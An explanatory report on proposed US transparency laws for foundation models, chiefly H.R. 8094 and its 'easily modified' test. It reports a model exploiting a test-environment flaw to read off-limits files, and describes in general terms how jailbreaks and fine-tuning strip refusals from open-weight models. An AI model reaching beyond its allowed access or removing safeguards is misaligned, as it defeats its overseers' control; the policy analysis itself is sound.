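# Transparency duties for foundation model developers and the test of whether a model could be "easily modified" to do dangerous tasks

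## Foundation models, their safeguards and the idea of a duty to disclose

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence model trained on broad data that people can use for many different tasks or adapt to new ones. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Since 2023, members of Congress have introduced several bills that would require developers to publish how they trained, tested and safeguarded such models, and California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for the largest ones. Any such law needs a rule for which models it covers. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 and the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), a House bill, both include the test of whether a model performs dangerous tasks well or "could be easily modified" to do so. How easily a model can be modified depends on what it consists of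 and who holds it.

### Weights, training and use

The term "foundation model" dates from 2021, when Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. The researchers chose "foundation" for models that were central to many products but incomplete by themselves. They also warned that everything adapted from a model inherits its defects, which is still one of the better reasons for wanting to know how a developer made its model. Some writers prefer "general-purpose AI", which Bengio, Clare and colleagues use for much the same models in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

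A model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that weights scale the signals passing between a network's artificial neurons, and so determine how it turns an input into an output. A billion weights (roughly the minimum in H.R. 8094's definition of a foundation model) take up two gigabytes at two bytes each, about as much as a film. A model a thousand times larger still fits on a few ordinary disks, and anyone who has the file and computers big enough to load it can run the model.

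The model can be written as a function, y = f(x; w), where x is the input (such as a question), w is the weights and y is the output. Training is the search for a good w. The developer's software starts with random weights, shows the model a passage with the next word hidden, compares the model's guess with the real word, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each adjustment replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the error, ∇L(w) is how the error changes with each weight, and η is a small step size. The software repeats this over trillions of words. Engineers call the method self-supervision because the correct word is already in the text, so nobody has to label it.

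Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Recent US laws and bills use it to identify "frontier models". In the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, the threshold is more than 10^26 operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A training run of that size cost over $100 million at late-2024 prices, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI.

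Fine-tuning repeats the training procedure, starting from the finished weights w. Further steps on a much smaller set of data, perhaps a few thousand examples, change the weights slightly. Developers do this before release because a freshly trained model only continues text and needs more training before it will reliably answer questions. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original run.

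Running a model (inference) changes only the input x and leaves the weights w as they were, whereas fine-tuning changes w. This difference matters when deciding whether a model has been "modified". A user who talks a chatbot into an answer it would normally refuse (a jailbreak) has found an unusual x, but the model itself is unchanged. Fine-tuning produces a new model, which its owner can copy and give away.

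### Where the safeguards sit

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. One kind is the trained refusal, which is stored in the model's weights. The developer fine-tunes the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals until it declines requests of that kind in general. This mostly changes what the model tends to do with its knowledge, so most of the chemistry it learned in training remains.

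Filters are ordinary software outside the model's weights. A second program, often a smaller model, checks each question before it reaches the main model and each answer before it reaches the user, and blocks any that look dangerous.

Developers can also intervene earlier by removing hazardous material, such as laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses, from the training data, so that the finished model has less to reveal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) presents this kind of data curation as a route to tamper resistance, meaning safeguards that survive deliberate attempts to change the weights.

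Companies that host their own models combine these methods and add monitoring after release, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its Second Key Update, calls defence in depth. In tests that the update cites, sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. So an "effective" safeguard on a hosted product makes misuse slower and more likely to leave traces with the provider, but does not guarantee that it will be prevented.

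### Three ways of providing a model

With a hosted service, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. The customer sends text through a chat window or an application programming interface, which lets one program call another. The customer controls the input x and a few settings. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, but they run it on their own machines, where they can inspect the data and refuse the job. The developer can also patch a filter overnight or close an account.

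An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Downloaders can fine-tune the model, edit the weights directly, and run the result with any software they like, without using any of the developer's. They usually lack the training data and the code that produced the model, so they cannot rebuild it or trace its behaviors to their source.

A fully open-source release usually includes the code and information about the data along with the weights. An outsider with enough money could then repeat the training with different data. The extra material greatly helps someone who wants to know how the developer made the model, but it hardly matters to someone who wants to remove a safeguard, because the weights are enough for that. H.R. 8094 exempts fully open-source models without defining them, and the exemption is easier to explain as a way to make information about models available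 than as a way to reduce danger.

Suppose a company offers one model both as a hosted service and as a download, and someone wants its help in making a nerve agent. On the hosted version, an input filter, the model's trained refusal and an output filter can each block the request, and an employee may review the account some days later. The downloaded copy has no filters unless the user installs them, and nobody monitors its use. It still has the trained refusal, which is part of the weights, but the user can remove that by fine-tuning. The remaining obstacle is then any gap the developer left in the training data, which a determined user can try to fill by fine-tuning on the missing material.

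Users may not have to remove a model's guardrails themselves. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face, a website where people share models, already carries thousands of "uncensored" variants, which are copies whose guardrails someone has deliberately removed. The developer cannot fix this afterwards because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, nobody can recall a released model.

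Open release has real benefits, and the *Singapore Consensus* lists several: it distributes power, reduces single points of failure and makes models easier for safety researchers to study. The same document holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. This bears directly on disclosure. A test of a hosted product measures the weights and the surrounding software together, so a developer can report an accurate, reassuring result that tells the reader little about what the bare weights would do. (A hosted model is also only one theft away from being a downloaded one. Nearly all the frameworks that CSIS compared require security measures, such as protecting the weights from unauthorised access.)

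### A duty to disclose, and other duties

A transparency duty is a legal obligation to publish specified facts about a model or file them with a regulator. Developers usually disclose these facts in a system card or model card, which describes the model's training, tests, limits and safeguards. Large developers already publish such cards voluntarily, and H.R. 8094 would allow them to use the cards to comply.

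The duty to disclose differs from other duties because a developer satisfies it by reporting truthfully, whatever the tests found. If a model card truthfully reports that the model gave useful help with pathogens in a third of its tests, the developer has complied, and the disclosure law does not stop it from selling the model. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the purpose of H.R. 8094 is to give the public transparency "but not to regulate AI".

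Under a duty to make models safe, the same developer would have to reduce the danger or withhold the model. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. The SAFE AI Act, a House proposal, takes the same approach. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) promises civil penalties and an emergency authority to stop dangerous models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft text would hold models to safety standards that the government sets.

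An audit duty requires the developer to let an outsider check its work. People easily confuse this with a disclosure duty because disclosure laws often mention audits. According to CSIS's comparison, the first version of New York's RAISE Act and a mid-2025 version of California's S.B. 53 would have required developers to use outside evaluators. Legislators removed this requirement from both, and the final texts only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement in its S.B. 315.

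A licensing requirement goes further than any of these because the developer may not release the model until the government approves it. In 2023, OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would now create such a regime.

Actual statutes combine these duties. CSIS found four recurring obligations in the frameworks it examined: to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and mitigate them. A company that must write, publish and follow a safety plan has more than a duty to disclose, though it still has considerable say over the plan's contents.

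Critics of the transparency approach object to that latitude. In a letter to Senate leaders of 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups wrote that transparency would continue to fall short without binding federal standards, and that the government should set them because companies could not be trusted to do so. Representative Don Beyer, who introduced H.R. 8094, presented the bill as a middle course. "We're trying not to be Europe," he said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, but also "trying not to be the Wild West". Eight months later he was one of the three members behind the SAFE outline, so he presumably thinks disclosure alone is not enough.

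### Who would use the disclosures

The sponsors of H.R. 8094 begin with the public, which generally cannot find out what data foundation models learned from or how developers tested them, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026). Beyer hopes disclosure will help users decide whether to trust a model. Few people will read a system card before asking a chatbot a health question. Journalists, consumer groups and the purchasing departments of hospitals and banks are more likely to read one, and they do so on other people's behalf. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a stronger interest in disclosure, since their products inherit the model's defects.

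Rights holders want narrower information. A novelist or news publisher needs to know whether a developer trained on their work before they can sensibly sue or ask for payment, and a general summary of data sources may not be detailed enough to tell them. Researchers need the methods behind a score as well as the score itself to repeat a test. CSIS notes that the report on frontier AI policy commissioned by California Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024 treats transparency as key to enabling safety research.

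Regulators can compare what a company published with what it did. They may also see more than the public does, because under H.R. 8094 some filings would go only to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency that would enforce the bill. An agency can also punish a false or missing statement, so even a pure disclosure rule can lead to a penalty.

### Timeline

- **October 2023:** President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for developers of "dual-use foundation models".
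- **December 2023:** Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced the first AI Foundation Model Transparency Act.
- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoed California's S.B. 1047, a much heavier bill than the state laws that followed.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signed S.B. 53, California's disclosure law for frontier developers.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act.
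- **March 2026:** Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced H.R. 8094 in the House.
- **Mid-2026:** Illinois enacted S.B. 315, the third of the state laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers.
- **July 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, whose duties vary with the size of the developer, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported.
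- **September 2026:** Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.
- **November 2026:** Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Beyer published the SAFE AI Act outline on the 19th, the day on which Trahan, according to Targeted News Service, released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act.
- **Early December 2026:** The SAFE sponsors followed with a discussion draft, and Schiff put forward the MONITOR Act.

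## What the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would make developers disclose

H.R. 8094 leaves the disclosure rules to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), so companies could not comply until the FTC had written them. The FTC would consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department, the White House science office and outside groups, including developers. The bill lists eight kinds of information that the rules must cover, but the FTC would decide how much detail to require. The rules would apply to "covered entities", which are organisations that provide a foundation model that meets at least one of four criteria. One of these is the "easily modified" test, or modification criterion.

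### From enactment to the first disclosures

No committee has acted on the bill since it was referred to House Energy and Commerce on 26 March 2026, according to LegisLetter's bill tracker, *H.R. 8094*. A second Republican, Brian Fitzpatrick, joined as a co-sponsor a week after the bill was introduced.

All the deadlines run from enactment. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the FTC would have to issue its rules by 1 January 2028. The rules would apply 90 days later, on 31 March 2028. The FTC would then have to review and update them by 1 January 2029 and every year after that.

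Fifteen months is a long time compared with the gap between model releases. Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) on 1 September and released the next version ten weeks later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). However, the rules would have to cover models both "before commercial deployment and during the lifecycle", so a single disclosure would not be enough.

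The FTC would follow the ordinary federal procedure of publishing a draft rule, taking public comments, and then issuing a final version. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the agency, told Bloomberg Government that companies might be wary of FTC rulemaking because critics accuse the agency of politicisation. Companies have some reason to care who runs the FTC, because it would decide what is required by a phrase like "sufficiently detailed summary", which could mean two paragraphs or two hundred pages.

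The deadline for the FTC's report to Congress looks like a drafting mistake. The FTC must report within a year of enactment on how it has established, implemented and enforced the rules. In the example above, that report is due on the same day as the rules, three months before anyone has to follow them.

### The eight kinds of information

Existing system cards and similar documents show roughly what developers would disclose under each item. Besides Anthropic's card, the most useful are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form the company filled in to comply with the European Union's AI Act.

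The bill's list begins with the sources of the training data, how the developer collects it, and whether the developer collects and keeps what people type into the finished model. Anthropic describes its data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models. It says its web crawler obeys robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should not access on a website. OpenAI's system card has only one sentence about "diverse datasets" and filtering, but its EU summary is much more detailed. The summary lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and three earlier GPT models that generated synthetic data. It also gives the dates of OpenAI's own crawling, from about March 2013 to May 2026, and states that OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations, subject to users' settings.

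OpenAI dated those two documents one day apart, so it plainly had the information when it wrote the system card, but it included it only in the document that a law required. This is decent evidence that a mandatory list can produce more disclosure than voluntary cards do. The EU form has limits, though. OpenAI describes the websites it crawled most by category ("academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories") and names none of its data partners. The EU law also uses the words "sufficiently detailed summary", so an FTC that copied the European form would probably get similarly limited answers.

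Developers would also have to give a "broad description" of the training data's size and composition, including demographic and language information. On the EU form, OpenAI ticked the boxes for more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the top brackets, so a developer with 11 trillion tokens would tick the same box as one with 100 trillion. Anthropic gives no size in its card's section on training data.

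Developers would also describe their data governance, meaning how they decide what to keep, remove or protect. Anthropic reports that it removes duplicates and filters data with classifiers. OpenAI reports using keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. It also uses a US government list of piracy sites to help decide what to exclude. These descriptions could show whether a developer removed hazardous biology from the training data, an important safeguard, but the bill does not specifically require developers to say so.

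A fourth item covers the model's intended purposes, its "foreseen limitations or risks", past edits to the model, its version and release date, its knowledge cutoff, and the developer's procedures for monitoring and responding to incidents. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the knowledge cutoff is June 2026. Under risks, Anthropic could repeat its judgment that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also reports that, during an outside partner's test, the model exploited a flaw in its closed test environment to read files it should not have reached. OpenAI's card opens with a dated change log that includes a 22 September correction to health scores from a misconfigured test. That log lists edits to the card, but the bill requires an overview of edits to the model, which outsiders can hardly detect.

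The languages item is the easiest to satisfy because developers may give either a list of supported languages or "information about" them. Anthropic's statement that Claude is multilingual and that quality varies by language might be enough, though it would not help a clinic choosing a model for its Vietnamese-speaking patients. The results on two multilingual benchmarks later in the same card would be more useful.

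The sixth item is the developer's effort to align the model with a standard. This can be NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (a voluntary guide), another technical standard the government has approved, or a model specification, in which a developer sets out how its model should behave and what guardrails it should have. Anthropic would cite Claude's constitution, and OpenAI its Model Spec. Since any one of these standards is enough, a company may measure its model against a document it wrote itself. This still has some value, because anyone can then compare the model's behaviour with the company's promises.

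The evaluation item is the most relevant to the danger that the modification criterion addresses. Developers would report performance on "public or industry standard benchmarks", from their own tests or an audit, and the model's precautions in twelve sensitive areas, including medicine, elections, hiring, cybersecurity and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Current cards already cover weapons and hacking at length. OpenAI, for instance, reports that Astra reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

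Everyday uses get less attention. The table of contents of Anthropic's card has headings for healthcare, elections and child safety, but none for lending, hiring, education or policing. When Don Beyer introduced the bill, his main examples were rejected loan and housing applications and faulty medical decisions, so the item would add most on everyday uses.

The Act's wording could let developers leave out some of their best evidence. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from difficult user conversations, and Anthropic runs its own evaluations of chemical and biological risk. A company could argue that it need not report such tests because they are neither public nor industry standard.

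The last item is the computing power used to train and operate the model. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. That is a number of machines, and a reader who wants the amount of computing also needs their speed and the length of the run:

operations = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

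If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days and 10^27 in just under four months. A chip count alone can therefore leave the total number of operations uncertain by a factor of ten. The bill requires only "information on" computing power, so the FTC would have to specify a unit.

Training data and training compute are also among the subjects on which companies voluntarily disclose least, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025). The index scored developers out of 100, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators and companies were added in 2025, which may account for part of the fall, but some companies did publish less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama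 4 model and that Google was very late with the documents for Gemini 2.5.

### Channels and redactions

Developers would publish a "consumer-friendly" version of the required information on their own websites. The FTC would host a central page with substantially similar information in machine-readable form, so researchers could compare all covered models with a short program instead of searching each company's website. Developers would send some material to the FTC alone, including personal data and anything that would compromise the model's cybersecurity. For example, a company that found a reliable way around its own filters could publish how often it worked and send the prompts only to the FTC.

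The Act would also require the FTC to let developers comply with "some or all" of it by publishing the required information inside a larger document, such as a system card. This would save companies from writing everything twice, but Anthropic's system card runs to more than 200 pages and is not consumer-friendly. The FTC would have to decide whether developers that use this option must also publish a plain version for the public.

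Developers may redact information when necessary to protect their own security, the model's security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. They must mark each redaction and briefly justify it. The clause applies to filings with the FTC as well as public documents, so a company could try to withhold information from the regulator too. The bill sets out no procedure for outsiders to challenge a redaction.

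Trade secrets are not among the permitted reasons. Beyer told Bloomberg Government that the sponsors did not want companies to give away their "secret sauce", but it is protected mostly because the listed disclosures are not very detailed. They include a summary of sources, a broad description of the data and an overview of edits.

### Enforcement and help for small firms

Breaking the rules would count as violating an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. Alston & Bird point out that the bill relies on the agency's existing powers and creates no new penalties. Under the FTC Act, the agency can ask a court to fine a company that knew, or should have known, that it was breaking such a rule. The maximum fine was $53,088 per violation in 2025, and each day of a continuing failure is a separate violation. Leaving out a required item for 100 days could therefore cost up to $5.3 million,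 a small sum for OpenAI but one that could put a startup out of business.

The bill also extends the FTC's authority to nonprofits and telecommunications carriers, which are normally outside its jurisdiction. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported that two Democratic and two Republican senators were introducing a transparency bill that the FTC would also enforce.

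The FTC must give a company at least 14 days' notice before taking any enforcement action. Under the bill's text, the FTC has to tell the company only that it is a covered entity. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models* instead describes the notice as a warning to companies found in violation. The FTC need not describe the breach, and a company that fixes its disclosures within that time has no guarantee that the case will end. The notice matters most under the modification criterion, because a company can count its users but may not know whether the FTC would consider its model easy to modify.

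Small businesses, and new ones in their first year, would get sample guidance, a machine-readable template, and several meetings with a technically proficient FTC representative. They would also get one three-month grace period without penalties, starting when the business becomes a covered entity, whether or not the rules yet apply. Under a literal reading, a startup whose model met one of the triggers in July 2027 would use up its grace period by October 2027, about half a year before it had any duties. The FTC could presumably interpret the provision more leniently.

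### What changed after 2023

Beyer and Anna Eshoo's original bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (H.R. 6881), had much the same structure, and the later version keeps several passages word for word. The changes reflect what the sponsors conceded and what they gained in return.

| Subject | 2023 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the list | FTC "shall consider" it | FTC "shall include" it |
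| Deadline for rules | 9 months | 1 year |
| Copyright | Findings on three lawsuits; a consulting role for the Register of Copyrights; information to help owners enforce their rights | None of these |
| Data labelling | How developers labelled data and checked the labels | Absent |
| Other information the FTC finds necessary | On the list | Absent |
| New items | – | Knowledge cutoff, incident procedures, languages, model specifications |
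| Sensitive areas | 10 | 12, with national security and critical infrastructure added |
| System-card option, redactions, 14-day notice, small-business help | None of these | All four |
| Money for the FTC | $10 million for fiscal 2025, then $3 million a year | None |

The most important change is from "shall consider" to "shall include". Under the 2023 wording, the FTC could have considered training compute and then left it out of its rules, which would be illegal under the 2026 wording.

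Copyright owners lost the most in the 2026 bill. The earlier bill opened by citing lawsuits against GitHub and Stability AI, and its first disclosure item included whatever information owners needed to enforce their rights. The first item now requires only a summary of sources, which may not identify individual works. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs still presents the 2026 bill as useful to artists and creators, and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA has endorsed it.

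The labelling item would have revealed something about how developers build safeguards. People who rate a model's answers help teach it what to refuse, and the 2023 bill would have had the FTC consider requiring developers to explain how they checked this work. Some of this information is public anyway. Anthropic's card, for example, has a short passage on the workers the company engages through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

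Most of the additions ease the burden on developers. Beyer said the sponsors had many conversations with the companies and tried to "minimize objections", and the system-card option and the redaction clause look like results of that effort. The FTC would have more to do than under the 2023 bill, including meeting small firms individually, but the new bill authorises no money for any of this work. Congress could still fund it through the agency's general budget.

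### No test after modification

H.R. 8094 can require a developer to make disclosures solely because someone could easily modify its model to perform dangerous tasks. But none of the eight disclosure items requires the developer to modify the model, or let someone else modify it, and report the results.

Several items come close to covering whether a model could be easily modified to do dangerous tasks. The "past edits" are changes the developer has already made, so disclosing them doesn't show what a stranger could do next. A model specification describes the guardrails a developer intends. The evaluation item covers the precautions that "the foundation model takes", so it applies only to a model whose precautions still work.

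A company might let anyone download its model's weights but keep its training data and code private, so it cannot claim the exemption for fully open-source models. The model refuses 99% of requests for help with a dangerous virus, but a few hours of fine-tuning would remove the refusals. The law covers the company because of this weakness, yet the company can comply by publishing the 99% figure and describing its guardrails, neither of which would reveal the weakness to a reader.

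The phrase "foreseen limitations or risks" may offer a way around this. A developer covered by the modification criterion can hardly claim that it never foresaw modification. The bill's definition of a foundation model also includes models that come with technical safeguards, so its drafters clearly did not want safeguards to exempt a model. The FTC could reasonably state in its rules or guidance that the ease of removing safeguards is a foreseen risk that developers must describe.

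This item would get the risk mentioned, but probably not measured. It says "foreseen" rather than "foreseeable", so it covers only what the developer actually expected, and a developer that never looked has less to report. It also requires only a description. "Users who fine-tune this model may weaken its safeguards" would arguably be enough, though it is true of nearly every model whose weights people can download. The bill also covers test results in a separate item, which gives a company a good argument that Congress did not intend this one to require testing.

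The FTC might instead rely on its general instruction to improve the transparency of "testing". Alston & Bird read the eight items as a minimum, so the FTC could add to them. But making a developer reveal the tests it has run is easier to defend as transparency than making it run new ones. The 2023 list would have given the agency a stronger legal basis, because its last item covered any other information the FTC found necessary to improve transparency.

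Some companies already go further than the bill would require. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its model, without any safeguards, and gives outside evaluators versions with and without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. In a test of simulated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests without "system-level safeguards", which is a weaker check than testing a helpful-only model because the trained refusals stay in place.

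A helpful-only test shows what a model can do once its refusals are gone. Whether the model could be "easily modified" also depends on how much time, money and skill an outsider would need to remove those refusals, which the test does not show. The FTC could require developers to publish any results they have from these tests, but that would give a company that had run none a reason to keep it that way, since it would have nothing to publish.

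## The "easily modified" criterion, word by word

A model meets the modification criterion if it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used these words to define a "dual-use foundation model". The 2023 bill included them in its definition of a foundation model, and H.R. 8094 makes them one of its four triggers. None of the three documents defines "easily", "modified" or "high levels of performance".

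### How the wording changed

The order's drafters were thinking of national security and gave three examples of dangerous tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mounting powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception. Ranjit Singh traces the idea in Lenhart, Adams and colleagues' *Lineage Entries*, a 2026 collection on how laws define AI. "Dual-use" is an old arms-control term for technologies, such as nuclear power, that people can also turn into weapons.

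| | Executive order | 2023 bill | H.R. 8094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | "Tens of billions" of parameters | "Generally" 1 billion | "Generally" 1 billion |
| Degree of risk | Tasks that "pose a serious risk" | "Could pose a serious risk" | "Could pose a significant risk" |
| Risk to what | Security, the national economy, public health or safety | The same | The same, plus consumer protection and civil rights |
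| Examples of tasks | Three | None | None |
| Models with safeguards | Still meet the definition | Still meet the definition | Still meet the definition, which no longer includes the criterion |
| Role of the criterion | Part of "dual-use foundation model" | Part of "foundation model" | One of four triggers |

Parameters are the same thing as weights. The order set a firm minimum, but the bills qualify theirs with "generally", so a model with 900 million weights might still qualify. The bills also added "could" before "pose", so a developer may owe disclosures because someone could modify its model to do something that could pose a risk. The order introduced its three examples with "such as", so they didn't limit the list, but they showed how much harm the drafters had in mind. The bills leave the examples out, so a reader has to guess how much harm is meant.

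### Commerce counted operations instead

Under the executive order, whether a company had to report depended on technical conditions that the Commerce Department was to set, not on the "easily modified" criterion. Until it set them, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a lasting rule in the Federal Register (2024). Commerce repeated the criterion among the proposal's definitions to describe the models it wanted to know about, but it used compute to decide which companies to question. A company would have to report if it conducted, or planned to conduct within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations, or if it had a very large computing cluster. The bureau would then send the company questions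 about its dual-use foundation models, including how they performed when testers deliberately attacked them.

The choice made sense for a rule that required advance notice. A company can estimate operations before training starts, but, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, nobody can generally measure what a model can do until it exists. However, the rule no longer considered how easily a model could be modified. It would have required a report for a huge harmless model but not for a small one that anyone could turn into a weapons adviser. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds.

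AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump rescinded the underlying order on 20 January 2025. H.R. 8094 therefore relies on wording that Commerce had planned not to use.

### What counts as exhibiting high performance

In the notation y = f(x; w), a model "exhibits" a skill if some realistic input x brings it out without any change to the weights w. A model that gives good weapons advice after a jailbreak therefore exhibits that skill, and its developer can't say that somebody would have to modify it first.

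It is less clear whether adding tools counts as modifying a model. A model connected to a search engine and a program that runs code can do much more than the same model alone, even though its weights are the same. The order defined an "AI model" as a component and an "AI system" as the larger product, which suggests that adding tools modifies only the system, but H.R. 8094 defines neither term.

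The bill's compute trigger counts operations used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so its sponsors evidently regard fine-tuning as a kind of modification. A court would probably read "modified" in the criterion the same way.

"High levels of performance" is meaningless without a comparison. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of difficult virology questions, human experts answer 60%, and the best model already free to download answers 69%. The new model's performance is high compared with the experts', but its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to what is already possible, is close to zero. The order's weapons example suggested comparing a model with what is already possible, because it concerned models that substantially lower the barrier for non-experts. The bills dropped the example without replacing it.

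*Legal Considerations* treats the phrase as a weak point. A regulator can establish with near certainty how many operations a company used, but it cannot be as certain that a model performs well at risky tasks, partly because good benchmarks for general-purpose models are notoriously hard to build. According to the paper, risk is also harder to measure than capability, and the criterion requires a judgment about both.

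A newer order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, lets one official decide how high performance must be. Agencies develop classified benchmarks for cyber skills, and the director of the National Security Agency determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The public can't check that decision. The order covers only cyber capabilities, sets up a voluntary programme, and has no equivalent of "could be easily modified". It leaves the agencies to decide whether the benchmarks measure a model with or without its refusals.

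### Which tasks, and how much risk

The criterion bases a model's risk on the tasks it could easily be modified to do. This works for weapons and hacking, where a more skilful model is more dangerous. It works less well for consumer protection and civil rights, the two subjects that H.R. 8094 added.

Much of the danger from a model that ranks job applicants is that it may do the job badly, for example by marking down qualified people because of their names. Taken literally, the criterion would cover a model that ranks applicants well but miss one that ranks them badly. Stan Adams raises a similar doubt in *Lineage Entries* about the European Union's AI Act, which covers models that perform many tasks "competently". He observes that incompetence is often the reason to regulate people.

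The wording makes more sense if "tasks" means harmful acts, such as writing convincing scam messages or identifying protesters from photographs, because a model that is better at these acts is more dangerous. If ordinary work like screening applicants also counted, nearly every capable foundation model would qualify, and the bill's user and compute triggers would cover few additional models. Courts are reluctant to read a law in a way that makes some of its clauses pointless.

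The additions may be a response to critics of the executive order. According to Singh, rights and labour groups objected that the order's most concrete category of model was based on national security alone. But Singh advises legislators to use the definition for weapons, cyberattacks, deception and frontier reporting, and to avoid it in laws mainly about consumer protection or workplace discrimination. H.R. 8094 goes against that advice. The bill's user-count trigger probably does more to address everyday harms, because it covers popular models regardless of their capabilities.

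The sponsors also replaced "serious" with "significant". In ordinary speech a significant risk can be smaller than a serious one, so an FTC lawyer could argue that the sponsors deliberately lowered the threshold. A company's lawyer could answer that the 2023 bill never became law, so it hadn't set a threshold.

Neither adjective specifies how to weigh probability against harm. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people is 100 expected deaths a year, the same as from a model whose bad medical advice reliably kills 100 people a year. Most people would call the medical risk significant, but some would call the attack risk speculative, even though it is the kind of risk the executive order was about.

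### What "easily" leaves open

The whole criterion can be written as a condition on the weights. Let P(w) be the model's performance at a dangerous task and h the level that counts as high. The model qualifies if

P(w) ≥ h, or there is some w′ with P(w′) ≥ h and cost(w → w′) ≤ c

where w′ is the modified weights and c is the greatest effort that still counts as easy. H.R. 8094 gives no value for h or c. It also leaves open whose effort to measure, which may matter more than either number.

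Whether a model can be "easily modified" depends on who would be modifying it. If a company hosts a model that reliably refuses to help with weapons, and sells no fine-tuning, its customers would find the model very hard to modify because they have no access to the weights. The company itself could easily remove the refusals, and may already keep a version without them. Someone who stole the weights could remove them nearly as easily. The executive order offers some support for considering thieves, since it required companies to report how they protected their weights. But if the developer's own access were enough, "easily" would exclude hardly any model with trained refusals, which is a good reason to judge ease of modification by what people outside the company could do.

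The level of skill required is just as uncertain. The FTC might assume an ordinary user, a competent programmer or a machine learning specialist. The ordinary user is a poor standard for an open-weight model, because one specialist can remove the refusals and publish the modified model for thousands of people who could not have done it themselves. A more sensible standard would be the most capable person who is likely to try modifying the model and willing to share the result.

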